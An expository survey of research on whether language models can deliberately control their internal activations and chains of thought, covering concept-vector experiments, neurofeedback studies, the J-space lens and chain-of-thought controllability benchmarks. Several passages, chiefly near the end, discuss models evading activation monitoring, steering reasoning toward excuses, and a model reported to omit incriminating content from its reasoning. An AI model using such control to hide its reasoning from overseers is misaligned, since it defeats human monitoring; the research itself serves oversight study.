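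### Thinking about one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first published online in October 2025) used concept vectors to study nine Claude models from Anthropic, where he works. He asked each model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other trials told it not to think about that word. The model wrote the same sentence either way, so any difference in its activations could not have come from a difference in what it wrote.

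In certain layers, the models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. This difference appeared in every model, whatever its general ability. Even when told not to think about aquariums, the models represented them above the baseline level, much as people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one.

Lindsey also told the model that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums, and the effect was much the same as with a direct instruction. This is close to the test that Kenton's account of agency suggests, in which an activation should rise when raising it would help the model and not otherwise. However, the promise of a reward may simply work as another way of giving the instruction, which weakens the evidence. A stricter experiment would set a task in which thinking about aquariums helped, and leave the model to work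 that out.

The gap might arise just because the prompt mentions aquariums in a positive or negative way. To check this, Lindsey used control prompts that mentioned aquariums in these ways without asking the model to think about them, such as prompts saying that the user often thought about aquariums or that the user didn't. The gap was then much smaller or disappeared, so the models were responding mostly to the instruction.

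In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest in the study, the trace of aquariums faded to the baseline by the last layer. The last layer determines the next token, so these models could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write the word. In some older models, the trace remained in the last layer, where it could still affect the next token.

The models Lindsey tested were better at changing their own activations than at detecting changes he made to them. When he inserted a concept vector into the activations of Opus 4 or 4.1 and asked whether the model detected anything unusual, it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength. The two tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the result fits the earlier point that control and monitoring can occur separately.

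### A simpler explanation

In these networks, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Lindsey suggests that some of this copying is fairly indiscriminate, which would explain why a trace of aquariums remains whatever the prompt asks. An instruction to think about aquariums might then mark the word for more attention, so that more of its information gets copied. Marking topics this way would be useful to models because people often ask them to write about a topic, and a request to think about one could use the same mechanism.

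The effect doesn't require a large or recent model. It also occurs in 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, which range from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" shows no clear trend with size, though each family includes too few models to rule out a modest one. As in the Claude models, prompts that only mention the word have a much smaller effect. The trace of the word fades most clearly by the last layer in the two largest Qwen3 models, but even models in which it persists to the end copy the sentence without adding the word.

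In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the attention mechanism is a more plausible explanation than the model monitoring and adjusting its own thoughts, although nobody has yet traced the mechanism in detail. But a simple mechanism is compatible with control. A spider may control its legs by a simple mechanism, and a person can raise an arm without knowing anything about the nerves involved. A more serious worry is that the words "think about" might trigger a response regardless of what the request means, like a program that deletes a file whenever the word "delete" appears. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary the request and check whether the activations change with its meaning.

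### What 25 models could and could not do

Kowalski and colleagues built a benchmark based on Lindsey's experiment that systematically varies the request. They ran it on 25 open-weight models from seven families, with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread, volcanoes and denim. They discarded trials in which the model miscopied the sentence.

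Most of their measures compare the projection with and without an instruction, in units of its normal variation:

d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

If the projection for bread averages 10 without an instruction, with a standard deviation of 2 between sentences, and rises to 30 with an instruction, d′ is 10. The measures of position and layer are similar, but they compare the place named in the instruction with other places. The measure of intensity is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the four levels are always in the right order and 0 if the order is random.

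| Ability | Instruction | Lowest and highest of the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a concept | Think about bread | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Pushing it below its normal level | Do not think about bread | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Setting its intensity | Think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Placing it in the sentence | Think about bread only at the beginning, in the middle or at the end | −0.22 to 6.77 |
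| Raising it on every type of word | Think about bread (result for the type of word with the weakest effect) | −0.54 to 4.03 |
| Choosing the layer | Think about bread only at a particular layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

To combine the results, Kowalski and colleagues convert each one to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They multiply the six numbers, take the sixth root to get an average G, and calculate the score as 2G − 1. In the order of the table, the values for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, are 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50, so G is about 0.77 and its score is about 0.54.

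That was the highest score, at 0.538, and the lowest was 0.059, for GPT-OSS 120B. The top score is better than it sounds, because a model with no control over the layer and no ability to push a concept below its normal level would score only 0.59 even if it were perfect at everything else. However, for three of the measures, "full control" means doing only 2% better than the best of these 25 models.

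Larger models did not score higher, and within most families the newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that training in reasoning may be responsible, or that control in newer models takes subtler forms, perhaps in the J-space, the set of internal representations that dispose a model to say particular words. The two GPT-OSS models were also run with reduced reasoning. The score measures how far a model's activations follow a certain kind of instruction, so a low score is poor evidence that a capable model lacks control in general.

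Many models could set the intensity of a concept, and in 11 of the 25, the rank correlation was above 0.9. But they responded less consistently to the word "intensely" than to numbers, and asking Mistral Small 3.1 24B to think intensely about a concept weakened it. This sensitivity to wording counts against control, but Kowalski and colleagues suggest that each model may represent the word in its own way. If so, the failure lies in understanding the request rather than in controlling the concept's intensity.

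The models could also choose roughly where in the sentence to think about a concept, most reliably at the end, but their timing was poor. When told to start thinking about bread after the fourth word, they started too early or too late, with no consistent pattern. The concept was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the", possibly because these need little of the network's capacity. The models could not confine it to punctuation or adjectives when asked.

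No model could choose which layer carried the concept. The reason may be structural, because control was strongest in the second half of the network and a layer cannot affect the layers before it. The failure also fits the idea that basic actions are the simplest commands one can follow. For these models, "think about bread" may be like "raise your arm", and "think about bread at layer 20" may be like an order to tighten one named muscle.

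Suppression scores are close to zero in nearly every model, and the highest is 1.45, for Gemma 4 31B. A score of zero means that a model told not to think about bread represents it as strongly as when nobody mentions it. But copying a sentence about a crowded bus does little to evoke bread in the first place, so these scores are weak evidence that models can suppress a concept. A fairer test would have the model copy a sentence about a bakery while trying not to represent bread.

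Whether a trace of the forbidden concept remains can also depend on the measure. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine for the concept stayed above its normal level, but the projection was near normal because the activation vectors had become shorter.

In people, deliberate control usually takes attention, so we would expect it to weaken when another task gets harder. Kowalski and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 3 27B differentiate and factorise polynomials while thinking about a concept. Its accuracy on the problems fell from 96% at the easiest level to 11% at the hardest. The concept's internal representation stayed elevated, although at the hardest level the estimated increase was too uncertain to rule out zero. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse. This lack of interference suggests a process closer to automatic copying than to effort, but the experiment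 tested only one model.

The ability seems to develop without anyone aiming for it. Developers have released versions of two models in the Olmo family from different stages of training, none of which explicitly taught the models to control their activations. The score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early on, rose to about 0.38 by the end of general training on text, and ended at 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger. The trend matters to developers because they use activations to monitor models, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models can already evade such monitoring.

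### Controlling a state or representing an instruction

These measurements may be accurate and still not show control. To obey an instruction about bread, a model has to keep track of the instruction. It might record that the side topic is bread, that the requested intensity is 4, or that the right moment is the end of the sentence, and this record would raise the measured activation along the concept vector for bread. An instruction to avoid bread might also leave a record, but in a different direction that the measurement misses. On this view, different prompts merely produce different representations of the task, which is weak grounds for saying that the model controls its activations.

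One can reply that the benchmark tries to measure whether a model can keep track of an instruction and adjust its activations to suit it. The activations differ depending on whether the prompt asks the model to think about bread, asks it not to, or just mentions bread. Requiring the model to also change its activations unasked, because doing so helps with some other task, would test what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

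An instruction can supply the aim, as the reply says and as an officer's order does for a soldier, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. When a woman obeys an order to raise her arm, her brain represents the order and her arm also goes up. In the benchmark, the higher activation may only be the model's representation of the instruction. The results on position are some evidence against this. A model reads the whole instruction before it starts to write, yet the concept's activation rises mainly in the part of the sentence that the instruction names. But the representation of the instruction could itself become more active when the model reaches that part.

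An experiment can avoid this problem by giving the model an aim without naming the concept. If nobody has mentioned bread, a rise in the activations for bread cannot come from the model processing what someone said about it. Neurofeedback works the same way, in that the children who moved an aeroplane with their brain waves had to find out for themselves how to move it.

### Neurofeedback for language models

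Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted neurofeedback to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They picked a direction in a model's activations and labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to how far the activations pointed that way. One direction separated descriptions of moral behaviour from those of immoral behaviour. The others were directions along which the activations naturally vary, most with no obvious meaning. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences, with no explanation of the labels, and then had to imitate one of the labels.

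In one version of the task, the model wrote the sentence itself. Its activations shifted as the task required, and they shifted further when it had seen more examples. It did best with the moral direction. Among the others, it did better with directions that account for much of the variation in its activations. In a second version, the experimenters supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the model could succeed only by processing the sentence differently. The effect remained but was much smaller.

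Li and colleagues conclude that models can control a small part of what goes on inside them. The control was not very precise, even in the first version. Examples meant to move one of the main directions usually moved that direction less than examples meant to move something else did.

Researchers also tested monitoring by asking a model to predict the label of a new sentence. The model's predictions improved with more examples but stayed well below what its activations would have allowed. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model's internal signals of belief and presents preliminary evidence that the model's reports shift when researchers alter those signals directly.

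### Why privileged access matters

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could pass Li's test just by reading the examples. If the sentences labeled 1 are about helping people, the model can write another sentence about helping people, and its activations will follow from the words. This is an indirect kind of control, like raising one's heart rate by climbing stairs. It also requires no knowledge of the model's internal states, since anyone who read the same examples could write such a sentence and produce the same activations by having the model read it.

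Aoki and colleagues therefore ask whether models have privileged access, a term from the philosophy of mind. You can know that you are hungry without looking at yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or from what you say. On their definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if two things are true:

- An outside observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably work the quantity out.
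- The model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

In one experiment, a model seemed able to tell its own temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random. But when other researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a factual sentence, it generally reported a low one. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

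Control doesn't always require privileged access. A man who uses a display to lower his heart rate may be unable to feel his heart, and a nurse can read the same display, but he has control because he can lower the rate when he wants to. Privileged access matters in these experiments because it helps exclude an alternative explanation. If an outsider could have moved the activations equally well by choosing the right words, the result is evidence only of the model's skill with words, not of an ability to act on its own internal states.

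### The same sentence, fifty times

To exclude that explanation, Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it. The score came from a classifier that used the model's activations to rate, for example, how positive the sentence was, but nobody told the model this. Positive activations earned high scores in the first condition and low scores in the second. In the third, the scores were random. If a model can control its activations, they should become more positive in the first condition than in the second.

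The four models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, mostly drifted in the same direction in all three conditions. Aoki and colleagues compared the first two conditions 120 times, across three kinds of sentence and five layers. Half of the comparisons used the classifier, and half used the model's own verdict on the sentence. In 45 of them the difference was statistically significant and in the right direction, but it was always less than half a standard deviation. These 45 included 19 of the 30 comparisons for Qwen3-8B, but only 6 of the 30 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

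The full paper of *In-Context Neurofeedback* concludes that the models do not demonstrate reliable control. This fits the results better than the conference abstract's statement that they do not demonstrate control. Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce 45 successes. They point out that failure on their task does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

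In Li's second version, the sentence was also fixed, and the effect was small. Aoki and colleagues think the model may have been planning its own moral sentence, and that this plan showed up in its activations even though the experimenters had replaced the sentence. Lindsey makes the same criticism and admits that his own experiment has a similar weakness. A model that is supposed to think about aquariums might be preparing to write about them, although he tried to prevent this by making clear that it didn't have to.

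A fixed sentence can leave a model room to change its activations. Participants in human neurofeedback often look at one fixed picture and still learn to change their brain activity. The think and don't-think experiments show that a model's activations can vary a good deal while it writes the same words.

### Separating the writer from the subject

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing the right words explains Li's result. The experiments used 42 measures of a model's activations, most of which are hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations turn from one word to the next. Each measure was scaled so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences. In some sessions, a model wrote sentences to raise or lower its own score. In others,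 a second model wrote the sentences, but the score still came from the first model's activations.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models barely moved theirs. However, Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better with its own activations than its general skill as a writer predicted. Aoki's suspicion was therefore largely correct. A model can learn from the scores which sentences work, without special access to itself.

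Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence constant and tested ten models over 30 turns. They asked each model to raise the score in some sessions and lower it in others, and they compared real scores with random ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the gap between the two kinds of session was 1.8 points larger with real scores than with random ones. The difference was 1.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

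These three effects are tiny, but they are better evidence of control than the much larger ones in the first experiment. The words were the same throughout, so the models could not have succeeded by choosing better sentences, and no instruction named a concept whose mention alone could have raised the score. In the two Qwen models, the effect also appeared within a few turns and lasted. Baldelli and colleagues can't yet say how the scores changed the activations, or rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower the number.

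Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the two Qwen models and rarely helped the others, so not knowing the target probably didn't limit their performance. This is unsurprising for the more abstract measures, since a person who learned which of her neurons an experimenter was recording would be no better at making them fire.

The contrast with people is partly due to training time. Li and colleagues note that people and animals who learn to control single neurons train for hours or days, and that their brains change physically as they learn. The language models had a few dozen turns, or at most a few hundred examples, and their weights stayed fixed. A closer comparison would let the weights change during practice, then fix them again and test whether the model could raise or lower the score on request.

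Following an instruction to think about something and learning to move a score also seem to be different abilities. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which moved the score with a fixed sentence, both ranked in the bottom five of the 25 models in Kowalski's benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B came third in the benchmark but could not move the score. Too few models took both tests to establish a pattern, but doing well on the benchmark does not guarantee that a model can steer its activations towards a target that nobody has described to it.

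## Accessible and automatic processing inside a language model

Models may respond better to a named topic than to a score because instructions reach only a small part of their processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) claim that language models keep a small set of representations that they can report, change on request and reason with, while most of their processing runs automatically. The researchers work at Anthropic and did most of their experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

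### Global workspace theory

The claim draws on a theory of the human brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors, for tasks such as vision and movement, which work in parallel and mostly without our awareness. To deal with anything new, they have to share information through a common channel, the global workspace. Every processor can use what is in the workspace, so the person can talk about it, keep it in mind and apply it to a problem. But the workspace has little room, and most of what the brain processes never enters it. For example, you may not notice a refrigerator humming until somebody mentions it, but then you can describe the sound or get up and shut the door.

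Neuroscientists have since worked out how neurons might do this. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, hold in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that entering the workspace is all there is to becoming conscious of something. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that and ask only whether some representations in a language model play the same role.

### The Jacobian lens

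People can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that dispose a model to say particular words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from what would happen if someone slightly changed the residual stream at one layer and one token. The change would pass through the later layers and alter the last one, both at that token and at later tokens. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian, and the lens uses the average of a great many:

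J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final(t′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers such pairs of tokens in a thousand varied texts. To read an activation, the researchers calculate

softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ translates the activation into the terms of the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W_U, the model's own scoring table, then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens make up the readout.

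The averaging matters because the effect of an activation depends on the context. Suppose a model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Strengthening its representation of spiders would make it more likely to say "8", so a lens based on this text alone would link the representation to "8". In other texts, the same change might make "8" less likely. If the effects on "8" in three texts are +0.9, −0.4 and −0.5, they average 0. If the effects on "spider" are +0.1, +0.6 and +0.5, they average 0.4. The average therefore reflects a general disposition to say "spider".

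The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Combining enough of these directions could produce any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be built from only a few, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The readouts make sense only from a little over a third of the way through the network until just before the end, where the prediction of the next word dominates.

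A readout might merely reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere. To test this, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was in the readout just before Claude answered, and when they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "rugby". They also took ordinary concept vectors, of the kind Lindsey used, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder, even though the remainder made up about 93% of the vector's variance.

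The method selects directions by their effects on words, so some link with report is built in. The role of these same directions in reasoning is more surprising. The word "spider" appears neither in the question about legs nor in the answer, but when the researchers replaced its direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6" instead of "8". Across 50 questions that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

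### Telling a model to hold or drop a concept

Gurnee and colleagues also had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about something else. When it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the readout, along with "imagine" and "thinking". When it had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed at later layers by "seven". Neither number is in the problem, so the J-space held more than a record of the instruction.

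To measure the effect more systematically, they counted the trials in which the target reached the top of the readout at any layer and any copied token. In the tasks with categories and arithmetic, the result depended on the prompt as follows:

| What the prompt contains | How often the target reached the top |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the target | Almost never |
| A remark that the target is irrelevant to the task | Sometimes, but much less often than after a mere mention |
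| A mention of the target, with no instruction | On most trials |
| An order not to think about the target | About as often as after a mere mention |
| An order to concentrate on the target | Slightly more often than after a mere mention |

Mentioning a target had nearly as much effect as an instruction to concentrate on it, so these figures are weak evidence that the models were following the instruction. In the earlier experiments with concept vectors, a mention had a much smaller effect than an instruction. The difference may be due to the measure used here, under which a target counts even if it reaches the top only once.

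Both suppression prompts name the target and discourage the model from attending to it, but calling the target irrelevant worked much better than forbidding attention to it. Perhaps this is because calling it irrelevant gives the model information about the task, while forbidding attention only draws attention to the target. If so, what enters the J-space depends on what the model takes to be relevant. Similarly, evidence changes people's beliefs much more easily than commands do.

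Concentrating on two things at once caused interference only when one of them was a calculation. Citrus fruits and farm animals frequently appeared at the same token, at about the rate expected by chance. But where either citrus fruits or the answer to a sum appeared, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers paired readouts from separate prompts. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task. People show this kind of interference too, though Kowalski had not found it in Gemma 3 27B using an algebra test.

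Another experiment tested whether instructions can affect processing outside the J-space. The researchers showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The instruction typically strengthened the name of the imagined property in the J-space by several standard deviations. Outside the J-space, a measure of the property itself stayed within about one standard deviation of normal, whereas examples that really had the property moved it by three to six. Similarly, a person who imagines that a red apple is green still sees it as red, and so can still use its colour to choose well.

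This result may also help explain why newer models scored low on Kowalski's benchmark, which measured whole concept vectors. The J-space part accounts for only 6 or 7% of a concept vector's variance. If a model changed that part alone, the benchmark would register the change at about a quarter of its size, since the square root of 0.065 is about 0.25. However, the two groups tested different models, so this is only a possibility.

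### The appearance of "damn"

When the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence about the painting, "bridge" appeared in the readout anyway, and so did "damn". When they repeated the test with 40 concepts, "damn" reached the top five words in the readout on 82% of trials, and a word beginning with "fail" on 93%. In the base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when the researchers told it to think about the concept.

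Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude seems to notice when its control fails, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that words such as "damn" might be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure. The forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so they had almost no successes to compare with the failures. An experimenter could create successes by removing the concept's direction from the activations while the model copied the sentence. If "damn" then disappeared as well, it would more plausibly be a reaction to the failure.

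Even if Claude notices its failures, this would be monitoring without control, as when a man knows he is blushing but cannot stop.

Another experiment may explain why suppression is so hard. In 63 items, Claude read a sentence that implied a concept, then had to name either that concept or a different one. One sentence, for example, implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. When the researchers removed the implied concept from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude could still name it when asked to, but when it had to avoid the concept, it gave that answer about five times as often as before. Claude apparently needs to represent France to avoid saying "France". An instruction not to think about France would then rule out the representation that Claude uses to avoid the word.

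### What works without the J-space

The same fact can affect a model's behaviour by more than one route. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for Spanish and French. Claude then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. Seven other passages gave much the same results. "Spanish" was in the readout during all of these tasks, so a concept can be in the J-space without the current task depending on it.

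With line lengths, even what appeared in the readout depended on the task. When Claude continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line break.

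The researchers then suppressed the J-space more generally by removing its ten strongest directions at each token, over a range of layers. They spared the words that Claude was most likely to say next, so as not to stop it from speaking. The heaviest version of this treatment divided twelve tasks into two groups:

| Little or no loss | Worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering questions that need two steps of reasoning |
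| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing a sonnet |

Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Two further tests used the same mathematics problems, one with a chain of thought and one without. Claude did much better when it could write out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space.

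The two groups do not clearly separate automatic tasks from deliberate ones. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, but the model did worse on trivia questions. Most people would also have to think harder to pick the odd one out than to answer an easy trivia question. The tasks the model could still do mostly involve selecting an answer, while those it did worse on involve producing one, so the treatment may partly interfere with producing content of any kind. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as whatever doesn't need the J-space. But then automatic processing would bypass the J-space by definition, and no experiment could confirm that it does.

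*J-Space* (2026), an independent article on Hugging Face, warns that the selectivity is not absolute, since stronger suppression can make the model's writing less coherent. It also reports that swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. In the article's small reproduction on an open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" came top of the readout in layers 22 to 24 of 34 for a prompt about the animal that spins webs. This is some evidence that the lens works on other companies' models, but a readout from one prompt does not test whether a model can control what the lens finds.

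The lens is also approximate, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some readouts make no sense. The researchers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. This last limitation matters most to the question of control, because it leaves open whether any of the model's goals determine what enters.

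### How far the brain and the model match

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, the J-space, like the human workspace, is reportable, small, and necessary for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. It also resembles a broadcasting system, since many parts of the network can use the same representation. The next layer can amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. They conclude that Claude has global availability, the first of two properties they think a conscious machine needs. The second is self-monitoring, and they count "damn" among its early signs.

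They also describe several differences:

- Ignition: in the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. When Claude received blends of two country names, its middle layers settled sharply on one or the other. Dehaene and Naccache think this points the right way but want more evidence.
- Capacity: people can hold three or four items in working memory, while about 25 directions can be active in the J-space. Many of these are variations on one idea, though. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all layers, and one or two at any single layer.
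- Anatomy: the theory predicts that the brain has special neurons with long connections for the workspace. The J-space shares its units with everything else.
- Recurrence: feedback loops sustain the brain's workspace even when nothing is happening outside. A language model has no such loops while it processes a token.
- Self: Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so it probably has no sense of continuing over time.

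The commentary is not fully independent of the paper. Its authors exchanged ideas with Anthropic's team during the work, and their suggestions led to some of the experiments, including the one about avoiding "France". They are also assessing support for their own theory.

The lack of recurrence limits how far a model could guide its own processing. Within a single token, a later layer cannot correct an earlier one. At the next token, a layer can look back only at what earlier layers computed. A late layer can otherwise influence an early one only through the text, which the model reads back as it writes. A model copying a fixed sentence cannot use the text this way because it cannot add anything to it. If one of its late layers detects activity related to the bridge, that layer has no way to suppress the activity in the early layers.

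### Whether access makes a process voluntary

Being able to report what is in its J-space would not make the contents voluntary for a model. People can report a pain, or a tune stuck in their head, without being able to get rid of it. Contents that change in response to an instruction are not necessarily voluntary either, because the words may have the same effect whatever the instruction is. Talking about lemons can make someone's mouth water whether you ask her to salivate or ask her not to. Developers can also change what enters the J-space, for example by training a model on what it would say if asked to reflect, but then the developers are exercising control rather than the model.

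A process can be voluntary without going through the J-space, just as a practised driver can change gear without thinking about it. Claude kept writing Spanish whatever the researchers put in its J-space, but it would presumably have switched to French if a user had asked. So automatic processing in this sense can still serve a system's aims.

Changes in the J-space that suit a task are better evidence of control when the prompt has not named the contents that appear. In the line-length task, numbers appeared when Claude had to state the length of a line, and at even more positions when it had to give only the first letter of that number. Nobody told it to think of a number in the second case, and it never wrote one. But this could be like ordinary remembering. If you ask a woman her grandmother's name, it comes to mind because she is trying to answer, though she does not decide which name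 comes.

There is a stronger case that the J-space contains states that control what a model does. In one experiment, Claude had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The readout contained "repeat" when A had made it happy and "switch" when A had made it sad. When the researchers swapped the two, Claude's choice changed in both cases. This is close to what List's first counterfactual requires of an intention, since Claude would have chosen differently without the original state. A plan for a rhyme worked similarly. Claude was going to end a line with "coming fight", but when the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light".

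The interference between fruit and arithmetic suggests a way to test whether Claude can also control the J-space itself. An experimenter could give Claude both tasks in every trial and change only which one matters more. If Claude controls what it holds in mind, citrus fruits should appear less strongly in the readout when the sum matters more, and its answers to the sum should be less accurate when the fruit task matters more.

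## Control over what a model writes, and telling intended words from unintended ones

Language models control some of their words better than others. If a user asks for an answer in French or without a certain word, a model will often comply. But in early 2026, most models failed when researchers set equally simple rules for their chains of thought, even though a model writes both its answer and its chain of thought one token at a time. By September, OpenAI had a model that could often follow such rules.

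### Rules for answers and rules for reasoning

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, built a benchmark of 14,076 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established test, in a subject such as science or programming, with one rule about the reasoning. Some rules forbid something, such as the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem. Others require an addition, such as a particular word after every sentence, or a style, such as all lower case. The score is the share of chains of thought that obey the rule.

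Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about what to write in 2.7% of its chains of thought and 61.9% of its final answers. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, scores across the 13 models tested ranged from 37.8% to 69.3% for answers and from 0.1% (DeepSeek R1) to 36.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model) for reasoning. No current frontier model scored above 15.4% for reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a summary by four of the researchers.

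The models often understood the rule and noticed that they were breaking it. GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, remarked in its reasoning that it had already written it, and then used it four more times.

| Change | Effect on control of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| A larger model (two open-weight families) | Rises, but levels off at larger sizes |
| More reinforcement learning (one Olmo model trained on mathematics) | Falls by more than a factor of ten |
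| Longer reasoning | Falls |
| Harder problems | Tends to fall |
| Telling the model that someone is monitoring or evaluating it | Rises by up to 4 percentage points |
| Searching automatically for prompts that improve control | Rises, but the gain carries over poorly to new kinds of rule |

Length may explain part of the gap between reasoning and answers, because a single use of a forbidden word breaks the rule. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of obeying the rule in each sentence. It would obey the rule throughout a 20-sentence answer about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), but throughout 100 sentences of reasoning only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), even though its control over each sentence is the same. But length doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 kept writing "XOR" after it had noticed the mistake.

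Control requires a path, information and an aim. A reasoning model seems to have the first two, since it produces every word of its reasoning and can read back what it has written. The aim is probably the weak point. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, and OpenAI has committed to not directly training the chains of thought of its frontier models to look a certain way. A model therefore gets much practice at writing whatever helps it solve the problem, but little at making that text follow other rules. People's skills also become harder to redirect with practice. One of the researchers suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so high because its training had put pressure on its chain of thought, but Chen and colleagues say that the mechanism behind the low scores is still poorly understood.

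A low score doesn't mean the chain of thought is involuntary. A man who tries to give directions to the station without saying "left" will probably slip, but he is still giving directions on purpose. The benchmark tests control over wording, and a model may control the course of its argument much better. A reader of the study worried that a model might learn to steer its reasoning towards respectable excuses for what it was going to do anyway. One of the researchers replied that this would probably take more effort than avoiding a word. But people, at least, often seem to find it easier to make excuses than to avoid a common word.

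### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from OpenAI's fuller report. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed rules about it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to break a rule, but all three figures are for reasoning of similar length, so length can't explain much of the difference.

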